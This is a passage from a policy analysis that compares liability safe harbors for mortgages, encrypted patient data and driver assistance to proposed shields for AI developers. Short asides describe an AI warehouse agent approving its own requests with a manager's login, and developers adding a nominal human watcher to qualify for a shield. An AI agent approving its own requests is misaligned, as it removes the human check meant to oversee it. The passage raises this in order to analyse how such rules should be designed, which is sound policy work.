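Lenders also had little idea how large the legal risk was. No borrower had yet sued under the rule when DeFusco and colleagues wrote, and the CFPB had taken no enforcement action by January 2019. Many lenders stayed inside the safe harbor. Of the 87 that told the CFPB how the rule had changed their business, 28 said they had introduced their own 43% cap. This is the behavior Morse describes, in which people who apply a safe harbor treat everything outside it as forbidden.

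The CFPB also obtained loan applications from nine large lenders. It estimated that from 2014 to 2016 the rule eliminated 63% to 70% of their home-purchase loans that were above the cap and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy. None of the nine charged extra for such loans. The loss is much larger than the 15% that DeFusco and colleagues found, but some borrowers they turned away may have borrowed elsewhere, and the nine lenders were not a representative sample.

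The effect may have faded over time. *The Effects of the Ability-to-Repay / Qualified Mortgage Rule on Mortgage Lending* (Hizmo and Sherlund, 2018) uses data from 2013 to 2018, mostly from small lenders. Among loans outside the exemption, the share above the cap fell by about 60% in the first year, with no immediate rise in price. The premium then rose to 35–38 basis points in 2016 and 2017, and by 2018 the share of high-debt loans had nearly recovered. Hizmo and Sherlund suggest that lenders first rationed credit, then became comfortable with the legal risk and passed its cost on to borrowers.

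If that is right, much of the initial change in the product came from uncertainty about the liability, and that effect wore off as lenders learned to price the risk. A similar shield for AI might look very effective in its first year and much less so by its fifth.

*Effects of the Ability to Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rules* (Bhutta and Ringo, 2015) found little effect when comparing applications from just before and just after the rule took effect on January 10, 2014. There was no sudden drop in loans with high housing costs relative to income, and only small changes in the market as a whole. The data did not include borrowers' other debts, so the study could not test the 43% cap directly. Even a large effect on jumbo loans would barely change the market-wide figures, because almost all other loans were exempt.

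Bhutta and Ringo did find that some lenders responded to the price threshold separating the full safe harbor from the rebuttable presumption. For small lenders that kept their loans, this threshold was 3.5 percentage points above the average rate. The number of loans dropped sharply there in 2014 but not in 2013, so at least some lenders valued the stronger protection enough to adjust a loan's price or reject the loan. However, the CFPB found that the weaker presumption had not reduced borrowers' access to higher-priced loans. A rebuttable presumption was apparently enough for most lenders, which is encouraging for those who don't want to give AI developers complete immunity.

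### Whether the loans became safer

A cap on debt makes borrowers safer only if loans above it are more likely to fail than the loans that replace them. DeFusco and colleagues tested this with loans from 2005 to 2008. They counted a loan as a default if, within five years, the borrower fell more than 90 days behind or the lender took the house. They compared loans above 43% with loans between 38% and 43%, adjusting for credit score, down payment, location and property type.

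| Year of loan | Extra defaults above the cap, jumbo loans | Extra defaults above the cap, all loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 2006 | −1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 2007 | 0.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 2008 | 7.8 points | 3.2 points |

For jumbo loans, the differences in the first three years are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2008 difference is large but is based on only 1,186 loans, because the jumbo market had collapsed by then. In the market as a whole, however, loans above the cap performed worse every year. The exemption therefore left the cap in force mainly where a high debt ratio predicted default poorly, and removed it where the ratio was a better predictor.

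Even a cap on the whole market would not have prevented much of the crisis. DeFusco and colleagues estimate that it would have lowered the default rate on 2008 loans by about 0.2 percentage points. The actual rate was 11%, or 34% excluding loans that borrowers had already paid off. They assume that lenders in 2008 would have reacted as jumbo lenders did in 2014. That is a big assumption, but the estimated reduction is so small compared with the actual default rate that a somewhat different reaction would hardly matter.

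The CFPB is more favorable to the debt ratio as a measure of risk. Among otherwise similar loans from 2006 to 2008, about 8% of those with a ratio of 20% fell at least 60 days behind within two years, compared with nearly 13% of those with a ratio of 40%. The two findings are compatible. Risk rises with debt over a wide range, but a cap mostly moves borrowers from just above the limit to just below it, and a difference of a few points changes the risk little. The CFPB also cites simulations by the economist Daniel Greenwald in which a debt cap dampened swings in house prices. Steadier prices would benefit everyone, but comparing individual loans would not reveal that benefit.

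Among loans above the 43% cap that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not buy, the share that fell behind on payments within two years stayed at 0.6% after 2014. Among those they did buy, it rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. The cap may not explain this difference, because a similar one appeared among loans below it. The CFPB found that the rule was generally not associated with better repayment.

Application data from the nine large lenders suggest why. Approval rates for unprotected high-debt loans fell for borrowers at every level of income and credit score, and the average rejected applicant had a higher income and credit score than before. The CFPB concluded that lenders were probably rejecting these loans to avoid lawsuits, not because the applicants were unlikely to repay.

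The banned features have a much worse record than high debt ratios. The CFPB found that 50% to 60% of the loans from 2005 to 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years had at least one feature the rule later banned or restricted. By the end of 2010, about 30% of the interest-only loans from those years had been seriously delinquent at some point, as had 27% of the loans with little or no documentation and 36% of the adjustable loans with an early rate change. If the rule had existed in 2005, it would probably have stopped some of these loans, although many of the borrowers might have defaulted on a plainer mortgage too.

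By 2014, however, lenders had largely abandoned these products independently of the rule. The CFPB estimates that 97% to 99% of loans from 2013 would already have qualified. Take-up of the shield was therefore almost universal from the first day, which makes it very weak evidence of the shield's influence. Still, 16 of the 87 lenders said they had dropped interest-only loans because of the rule, and 17 said they had dropped balloon payments. The CFPB claims the rule's main benefit will be to keep risky products from returning in the next boom, which is plausible but can't be tested until then.

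Even a loan feature with a terrible record is more dangerous for some borrowers than for others. The few interest-only loans that lenders made between 2012 and 2015 had lower early delinquency rates than the market as a whole, because they went mostly to people with high credit scores and large down payments. A rule based only on the product treats these borrowers the same as those who need the low initial payment to afford the house.

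### The exemption and the end of the debt cap

The CFPB created the exemption because it feared that lenders in a fragile market would make only qualified mortgages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFPB estimated that 76% of loans in the 2011 market would have received the full safe harbor without the exemption, and more than 95% would have counted as qualified with it. The exemption was due to end by January 2021, or earlier if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac left government control, which had begun in 2008.

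The agency expected the two companies' share of the market to shrink in the meantime, but it stayed high. In 2017 Fannie Mae relaxed its standards for borrowers with debt ratios between 45% and 50%, and Hizmo and Sherlund found that high-debt lending rose in the exempt market that year. Lenders had full protection on these loans but none on a slightly larger loan to a borrower with the same ratio. For most of the market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now set the debt limit by deciding which loans they would buy. Aguirre's plan to let industry groups help define "narrow" and "passive" carries a similar risk, since whoever controls the definition can widen the shield without a legislative vote.

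Extrapolating roughly from the jumbo market, DeFusco and colleagues estimated that ending the exemption and applying the cap to all home-purchase loans would have cut lending by about $12 billion in 2014.

In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the cap with a price test. Under the new rule, most loans qualify if their annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the average for borrowers with good credit. Lenders must still consider the borrower's debts, but no particular ratio disqualifies a loan. The rule kept the bans on risky features and the 1.5-point line between the safe harbor and the rebuttable presumption. The exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ended in October 2022, when the new test became mandatory.

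A loan's price has an advantage over a debt ratio because it reflects everything the lender knows about the borrower, including credit history and down payment. A lender could get a risky loan past the test by charging too little, but it would lose income on every such loan. A more serious weakness is that lenders can all underestimate the chance of default at once, as in a boom, and then price risky loans low enough to pass. For AI, the closest equivalent might be the premium an insurer charges a developer, which would have the same weakness if insurers misjudged a danger they had never seen.

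The debt cap was easy to calculate and to check in court, and lenders adjusted to it very precisely. This did little good because loans at 44% were hardly more dangerous than loans at 43%. A limit on training compute would be similarly easy to check, so before tying a shield to one, a legislature should ask whether models just above the limit do more harm than the models developers would build to stay below it.

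## Patient data, where the shield depends on encryption

Encryption looks like a better condition for a shield than a borrower's debt ratio. It scrambles files so that a thief who steals a laptop cannot read them without a secret key, such as a password. In the 2000s many American states excused companies from a costly legal duty if they encrypted their customers' data. Hospitals in those states installed more encryption, but hospitals that used it did not have fewer publicized data breaches.

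### The duty to notify

In 2002 California passed the first general law requiring companies to tell customers when someone obtains their personal data without permission. By 2018 every state had one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) describes two purposes for these laws. People who learn of a breach can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and having to announce a breach gives companies a reason to prevent one. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker 2011) cites an analysis of 225 breaches in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement.

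Most states made an exception for encrypted data in their breach notification laws. This safe harbor covers only the duty to notify, so a victim who learns of the breach some other way can still sue. But few people sue over a breach they don't know about, so in practice the exception also reduces a company's liability.

Miller and Tucker reviewed the text of the laws in force at the end of 2008. In 26 states, a company that lost encrypted data did not have to notify its customers, even if it had also lost the key. Another ten states withdrew the exemption if the key was compromised. The difference matters because people often store keys carelessly. In August 2006, a thief took a laptop from the car of a nurse at Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan. The laptop held the names, social security numbers and care details of 28,400 patients. The files were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username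 and password with the computer. Under a blanket exemption, a hospital in that position would not have to tell the patients.

The security software industry lobbied for broad exemptions, arguing that encrypted data is worthless to a thief. Critics replied that keys go missing and that even trivially weak encryption could satisfy the wording of most of these laws.

### Whether hospitals encrypted more

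Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They got data on each hospital's use of encryption from an annual industry survey and data on breaches from the Open Security Foundation, whose volunteers collected reports from the news and public-records requests.

In states with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose laws had no blanket exemption, it rose only from 50% to 54%. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Miller and Tucker estimate that the exemption raised a hospital's chance of using encryption by about 11 percentage points.

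Hospitals in the exemption states started further behind, so they might have caught up anyway. Miller and Tucker ran a falsification check using the seven states whose notification laws left out organizations already covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Hospitals there had no duty to notify under state law, so an exemption from that duty should have made no difference to them. Encryption rose by nearly the same amount with or without one, about 8 percentage points in the states in this group with a blanket exemption and 7 points in the others. The group is small, but the result suggests that the exemption itself, rather than the kind of state that passes one, explains the extra encryption. It also shows that many hospitals were adopting encryption without any reward from state law.

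Companies seem to have responded less to the general threat of having to announce a breach. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, tracked how promptly 213,810 companies updated their web server software. Companies with older versions were more likely to suffer a breach. California's disclosure law led companies based there to run software that was only about 2% to 3% newer than it would otherwise have been. The law exempted encrypted data but offered no exemption for keeping servers up to date. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast fits the argument that a shield steers design by specifying which measures earn protection.

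### Whether patients' data became safer

In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized breach. The rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher at hospitals with encryption than at otherwise similar hospitals without it (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65 points).

An obvious explanation is that hospitals with more data and laptops to lose, such as large ones with elaborate electronic records, are more likely to encrypt. When Miller and Tucker adjusted only for state and year, the gap was 1.2 points. It fell to 0.6 when they accounted for each hospital's size and finances, and to 0.4 when they added its other software. Since each adjustment shrank the gap, differences they could not measure might account for the rest.

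They used the exemption to deal with this problem. Some hospitals encrypted because their state's law rewarded it, rather than because their data was unusually tempting or exposed. If the exemption affects breaches only by encouraging encryption, the change in breaches that follows from this extra encryption measures encryption's effect. By this method, encryption raised the breach rate by 1.5 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.9.

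Miller and Tucker suggest that the estimate is larger because hospitals that encrypt for a legal reward do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect their patients. If so, AI developers who add a control only to earn a shield may also be the ones who care least whether it works.

However, the 1.5-point figure is hard to take literally. About half the hospitals used encryption, so an effect that large would mean encryption more than doubled a hospital's risk. Miller and Tucker call the effects from an earlier version of the statistical model implausibly large.

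The way breaches became public could also distort the result. Notification laws may bring more breaches to light, but the estimate fell only to 1.2 points when Miller and Tucker left out 39 cases from official state databases. The exemption, by contrast, lets hospitals avoid disclosing encrypted losses, which should make encryption look better than it is.

Miller and Tucker also broke the breaches down by cause. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the yearly breach rate that went with encryption. "Uncertain" marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

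| Cause | Compared with similar hospitals | Same hospital before and after | Using the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Lost equipment | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.3 (uncertain) |
| Theft | 0.01 (uncertain) | 0.3 (uncertain) | 0.6 (uncertain) |
| Fraud | Under 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Miller and Tucker conclude that encryption was associated with more breaches from lost equipment and from fraud by insiders, but not with more theft. This pattern is fragile because each category contained few cases and the size of the associations varies greatly from one method to another. The before-and-after comparison covers only four years, so they caution against relying on it. They could not test hacking because there were only eight cases, all at hospitals that used encryption.

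Carelessness might explain the increases. Employees may take less care of a laptop they think nobody else can read, and managers who feel safe from outsiders may neglect to control which employees can open patient records. Miller and Tucker compare this to the theory that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. They call the explanation speculative because they had no data on training or access controls. A confirmation step on the warehouse agent could have a similar effect if the night manager, relying on the agent to ask first, stopped checking the temperature.

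The survey recorded encryption only as a yes or no. A hospital that encrypted one database counted the same as one that encrypted every laptop, so some of the lost data may not have been encrypted. The sample also overrepresented larger hospitals.

A more basic problem is that counting breaches is a poor way to judge encryption, which is meant to make a lost laptop harmless, not to prevent the loss. The study counts a lost laptop whose files nobody can read the same as one that exposes thousands of patients, so encryption could have spared patients a great deal of harm even if the number of breaches rose. The count is a fairer test when the breach is fraud, because a dishonest employee with access can read the files even if they are encrypted. At the mortgage lender Countrywide, which advertised its encryption, an employee downloaded records on up to two million people between 2006 and 2008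 to sell to mortgage brokers.

Miller and Tucker offer some evidence that not all the losses were harmless. In a survey they cite, 8% of organizations reported trouble with a lost key in the previous two years. Nine of the hospital breaches in their data led to reports of consumer lawsuits, and all nine hospitals used encryption. But nine cases cannot show how much harm patients suffered. There is fairly good evidence that the exemption changed hospitals' technology, though its effect on patients remains unknown.

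### Closing the lost-key loophole

States have since narrowed the exemption. Colorado's 2006 law excused the loss of any encrypted data, but the state now requires notice if the key is lost too. Tennessee repealed its exemption in 2016, so companies had to report even the loss of data that nobody could read. The lawyers Dempsey and Carlin, quoted by the data-privacy consultant Cook, write that Tennessee restored the exemption in 2017 after criticism, but only if the encryption meets a named federal standard and no unauthorized person has acquired the key.

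Federal rules for health data take a similar approach. A hospital does not have to report the loss of properly encrypted records, as Holland & Hart's *Encrypt Your Devices or Face HIPAA Penalties* explains. But it loses this exemption if it keeps the decryption key on the same device as the data, according to the National Law Review.

A shield for the warehouse agent's confirmation step could have the same loophole. If the operator gave the agent the manager's login, the agent could approve its own requests, even though the step would still formally exist. A statute would need to require that only a person can give approval.

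Closing the loophole may have helped consumers. Kesari used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies from 2000 to 2020. He compared each state that began requiring notice when the key was lost with a combination of other states whose combined earlier rates had closely matched its own. The change was associated with about 11% fewer reports. Customers who received more notices may have protected themselves better, or companies may have improved their security to avoid sending notices, which is the effect California's legislators expected.

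This evidence is closer to measuring harm than a count of breaches, but it has weaknesses. Many victims never report identity theft, and a national company may change its practices everywhere when one state changes its law, which makes states harder to compare. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, found that encryption rules were associated with *more* identity theft. Kesari attributes the disagreement to the different years and statistical methods.

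Another of Kesari's results supports exemptions that companies have to earn. Reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies announce even breaches they judged harmless. States that excuse such breaches typically require an investigation first. Kesari suggests that being able to investigate, or the hope of avoiding an announcement, may lead companies to improve their security.

The underlying duty to notify may have little effect by itself. Kesari found that a state's first notification law reduced identity theft reports by about 6%, close to an earlier estimate. But Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches.

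### Shields for a security program

Newer state laws protect companies from lawsuits over data breaches, and most reward companies for having a whole security program instead of one technology. Ohio's law, the model for most of the others, grew out of a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide. Curtiss (2026) recounts in *Carrot Beats Stick* that five years of investigations and settlement talks never established what "reasonable security" meant. The state's attorney general then asked a group of experts which practices companies should follow and how to get companies to adopt them.

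Under the resulting law, a company must create and follow a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal standards agency NIST. If it does, it has an affirmative defense against claims that poor security caused a breach. Some AI laws likewise reward companies for following a risk framework. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists the state laws on data breaches, which vary widely:

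| State and effective year | Main condition | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2010 | Encrypt personal data that leaves the company's systems, or follow the card industry's standard if it accepts payment cards | No damages for a breach, except after gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a recognized security program | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Reasonably follow such a program | Affirmative defense, which can extend to claims over a poor response or late notice |
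| Connecticut, 2021 | Follow such a program | No punitive damages, except after gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | Follow such a program and spend enough on it | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024, and Nebraska, 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and willful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas, 2025 | Follow such a program and have fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |
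| Oklahoma, 2026 | Use reasonable safeguards and notify victims | No civil penalties, and an affirmative defense to suits under the act |

The Tennessee and Nebraska laws don't require a security program, so they give companies little new reason to improve their security. Governors in Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, argues that Ohio's law in effect defines reasonable security as a process. This approach avoids the main weakness of the encryption exemption, because a good program also covers passwords and employees' access to data. Miller and Tucker recommended broader measures of this kind. But a process is harder to verify than a technology. A company using the Ohio defense must prove that its program "reasonably conforms" to the framework, which could lead to much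 the same argument in court as a negligence case.

Iowa tried to make the test more exact. A company's program is large enough if it costs at least as much as the company's "maximum probable loss", which is the possible damage from a breach multiplied by its probability. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) points out that a company that expects to lose $5 million would have to spend $5 million. It would have to spend that much to qualify for the shield even if a $1 million program could prevent nearly all of the loss. Curtiss notes that a company could also exploit the shortage of data about breaches to calculate a low probability and qualify with a cheap program.

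*As States Offer Data Breach ‘Safe Harbors,’ Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Dissent, 2021) reports that lawyers expected some companies to ignore these laws because of the work involved. Companies that already followed NIST's framework or HIPAA could qualify with little extra effort, so the shield would go mainly to those that needed no incentive to comply. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that such laws deny victims compensation and encourage a race to the bottom.

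No published study appears to have measured whether these laws improved security or reduced breaches. Curtiss wrote in January 2026 that their impact was yet to be seen, and that no court had tested Ohio's law in the more than seven years since it took effect. A sponsor of Ohio's law thinks it may be discouraging people from suing, which would benefit companies whether or not their security had improved.

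Some evidence supports compulsory rules. *What Work?*, a dissertation on cybersecurity policy, found that New York's mandatory security rules for financial companies reduced breaches, though the effect may not carry over to other settings. The dissertation also recommends standardizing the reports that companies file after a breach, so that researchers can measure what each law achieves.

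## Driver assistance, where liability depends on the level of automation

Aguirre would exempt an AI system from strict liability if it can do very little without a person's direct involvement. Liability for automated cars already depends on a similar distinction. The driver is generally responsible for how the car drives if they have to supervise it, while the manufacturer is generally responsible if the driver may look away. In 2025 and 2026, three large carmakers retreated from unsupervised systems to supervised ones. The supervised systems that BMW and Mercedes-Benz now sell work on more roads and at higher speeds than the unsupervised ones they dropped. There is little evidence that supervised systems prevent crashes.

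### Who is driving at each level

The standard scale of automation has six levels. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, from the federal road safety regulator, describes them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and watches the road throughout |
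| 3 | Handles all aspects of driving, but may ask the person to take over | Stays available |
| 4 | Does all the driving within limited service areas | Rides |
| 5 | Does all the driving on all roads | Rides |

The levels of automation indicate who is responsible for watching the road, and they are a poor guide to how much the car can do. A basic Level 2 car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. A more advanced one, often called Level 2+, may also turn at junctions and stop at red lights. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that such a car can be practically indistinguishable from a robotaxi. It remains Level 2 because its manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

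The manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward, according to market analysts at S&P Global. This allocates liability between driver and manufacturer but is not a statutory safe harbor, and a carmaker does not apply for it or prove anything to an agency. The carmaker labels the system Level 2, tells drivers to pay attention, and can then blame them for crashes. The effect is much like a liability shield for systems with limited autonomy. Many state laws on autonomous vehicles also start at Level 3, so they don't cover Level 2 cars.

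Robertson (2024) argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that under existing American law, the person in the driver's seat probably does not bear full responsibility, contrary to what Tesla and many other carmakers maintain. A victim can sue the manufacturer over a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the court can divide the damages between the manufacturer and an inattentive driver.

### Why carmakers retreated from Level 3

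BMW introduced a €6,000 Level 3 option for its 7 Series in March 2024. Drivers could read a book or watch a film, but only on motorways with separated lanes and at no more than 60 km/h, so it was mostly useful in traffic jams. Mercedes's equivalent, Drive Pilot, could reach 95 km/h in Germany. Both companies decided to leave these systems out of their updated flagship sedans in 2026, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 program in 2025.

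BMW's new supervised system costs €1,450 on the iX3, an electric SUV. The driver can let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h and approve a lane change by glancing at the side mirror. In cities, the car stops at red lights and sets off again by itself. Mercedes's system can change lanes and navigate through heavy city traffic. With both systems, the driver must keep watching the road.

BMW said that Level 3 offered customers limited benefit and that few wanted it. Stellantis cited cost, limited interest from buyers and the difficulty of validating the system. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and the American rules, which require certification state by state. Its system worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. These reasons don't include liability, but carmakers have little interest in publicizing doubts about their own products. S&P Global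 does list liability as a main cause of the shift, alongside development costs and regulatory hurdles.

These explanations overlap. S&P Global links the low speed limits and narrow operating conditions to the manufacturer's liability while the system is on. If that's right, liability also helped make the product unattractive. Hardware is another example, because a car whose driver is reading needs backup steering, braking and power in case the main systems fail. Mercedes's supervised system already has lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and those backups are the main thing it still needs to reach Level 3.

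Liability cannot be the whole explanation, however, because BMW and Mercedes both accepted it when they put Level 3 on sale. Mercedes is now developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, either of which would make it liable for much more driving. Regulation also favors Level 2. United Nations rules now permit Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, but each country must adopt them into national law, and only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. By contrast, BMW can offer its supervised system in 60 countries under its existing certification, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*.

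Companies have also retreated from full self-driving for reasons that had more to do with engineering than liability. In 2022 Ford shut down Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, and moved toward driver assistance. Robertson describes this as part of a wider shift, after companies found the last 10% of the problem much harder than the first 90%.

Driver assistance has no equivalent of the exempt mortgages that let DeFusco and colleagues isolate the effect of the law. Few people would pay €6,000 to read in traffic jams when €1,450 buys help on the whole motorway, so the first Level 3 systems would probably have struggled even without the liability. But mortgage lenders gave up a lot of business over a legal risk they priced at about a tenth of a percentage point, so liability could have been enough to turn carmakers against a product that was already barely worth selling.

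The line between Levels 2 and 3 led these companies to require drivers to keep watching the road and to leave out the backups needed when drivers may look away, but it did not lead them to build less capable cars. An AI developer seeking a shield for passive systems could similarly keep everything its agent can do and add a person who is supposed to watch it.

### Whether supervised cars crash less

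More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered Level 2 automation, also called partial automation. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because the same cars usually have automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes by itself. A fair study would compare cars that have both with cars that have only emergency braking.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, made that comparison. Its study, *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), examined police-reported crashes in 17 states involving model-year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. The Nissan results initially seemed to favor automation. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings hit the car in front 49% less often than Rogues without these features (IIHS, 2024). The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise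 control and 62% for those with Nissan's full Level 2 system.

Cicchino then looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people would rarely use the Level 2 system. The advantage was the same there, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explained it. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because Rogues with Level 2 were more likely to have decent ones and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark.

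Among the BMWs, Level 2 made no significant difference to crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. Cicchino could not test its effect on rear-end crashes, because the BMWs with Level 2 also had better emergency brakes.

Insurance claims follow a similar pattern. IIHS reports that emergency braking and warnings reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% for the Nissans and 13% for the BMWs. The Level 2 systems brought no further significant reduction. Cicchino also cites a study of GM's Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk, and another that adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for road type. After the adjustment, the rates with and without Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, were closer together than Tesla had reported.

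The data in these studies show which cars had the technology but not whether drivers had switched it on, which could hide a real benefit. The cars are also old, and newer systems may be better. But the results don't show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous on average, either. On this evidence, Level 2 looks like a convenience, as IIHS describes it.

Two fatal collisions in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, show how driver supervision can fail. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

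NHTSA is investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, because cars using it ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agency initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of them with injuries. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in. It has also moved a separate inquiry, into how FSD handles poor visibility, to a formal engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. That is one step short of forcing a recall, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

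### Why people supervise reliable automation badly

Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive during boring tasks, and better automation makes this problem worse. Koopman imagines a car that is supposed to halt at stop signs. If it misses half of them, the driver will keep a foot near the brake or turn the feature off. If it has stopped correctly 999 times, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it misses the thousandth sign.

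A trip can go from normal to fatal within seconds, but a driver whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. Drivers can lose focus even when they know the system's limits. Research reviewed in IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) found that drivers' minds wander more as automation improves, and the institute warned that this happens even to people who have resolved to concentrate.

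Carmakers try to counter this with reminders, but drivers adapt to those too. In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose 26%, while that of escalated warnings fell 64%, according to Quartz. The drivers were apparently learning to respond just in time to stop the warnings, then taking their hands off the wheel again. If a company reported only the escalated warnings, its customers would seem to have become more attentive.

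IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a companion study of people using Volvo's system. The researchers linked the technology to more distraction in all three groups they followed, one of which was distracted more than 30% of the time while the automation was on. They could not tell whether changes to the system's software mattered.

Some Tesla owners now leave most of their driving to FSD. An Uber driver in San Francisco estimated that he uses it 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). This is one enthusiast's guess and can't be generalized to the average owner, but it does show that a Level 2 system can handle nearly all of a professional driver's working day, which is when Koopman would expect attention to fade.

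Tesla also promotes FSD to people who may be poor supervisors. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using the system to run errands and visit her family. A personal injury lawyer told Osmonbekov that slow reactions or failing eyesight can make someone want such a car and also make them a bad backup driver.

Similarly, the night manager in the warehouse might stop reading the agent's requests because they had nearly always been sensible.

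### Blaming the driver, and the Florida verdict

If carmakers know that drivers will stop paying attention, the driver may be there mainly to take the blame for crashes rather than to prevent them. Koopman uses the term "Level 2 Loophole" for the legal side of this, where a company can avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles by involving a person somehow and calling the system Level 2. The person could sit in a remote office and watch ten cars at once. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons."

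Drivers are sometimes to blame. In a 2026 case in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla's position held up well in court for years. By the summer of 2025, Autopilot had been linked to more than a dozen American deaths, but no litigated case had produced a significant finding of liability, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That changed with a crash in Key Largo, Florida.

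On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator and raised his speed to 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

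The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) includes evidence for both sides. McGee, the driver, admitted that driving safely was his job and that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. One of the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that the same crash could have happened without Autopilot.

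On the other hand, the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned McGee nor braked. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on a two-lane county road. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which cut off Autopilot. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of it.

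The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the $129 million in compensatory damages about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

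Tesla owed only a third of the $129 million in compensation because the driver had a duty to supervise. At Level 3, where the manufacturer is answerable for all of the driving, it would presumably have owed the full amount. The driver's duty did not reduce the punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal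 as pending, with no update since July.

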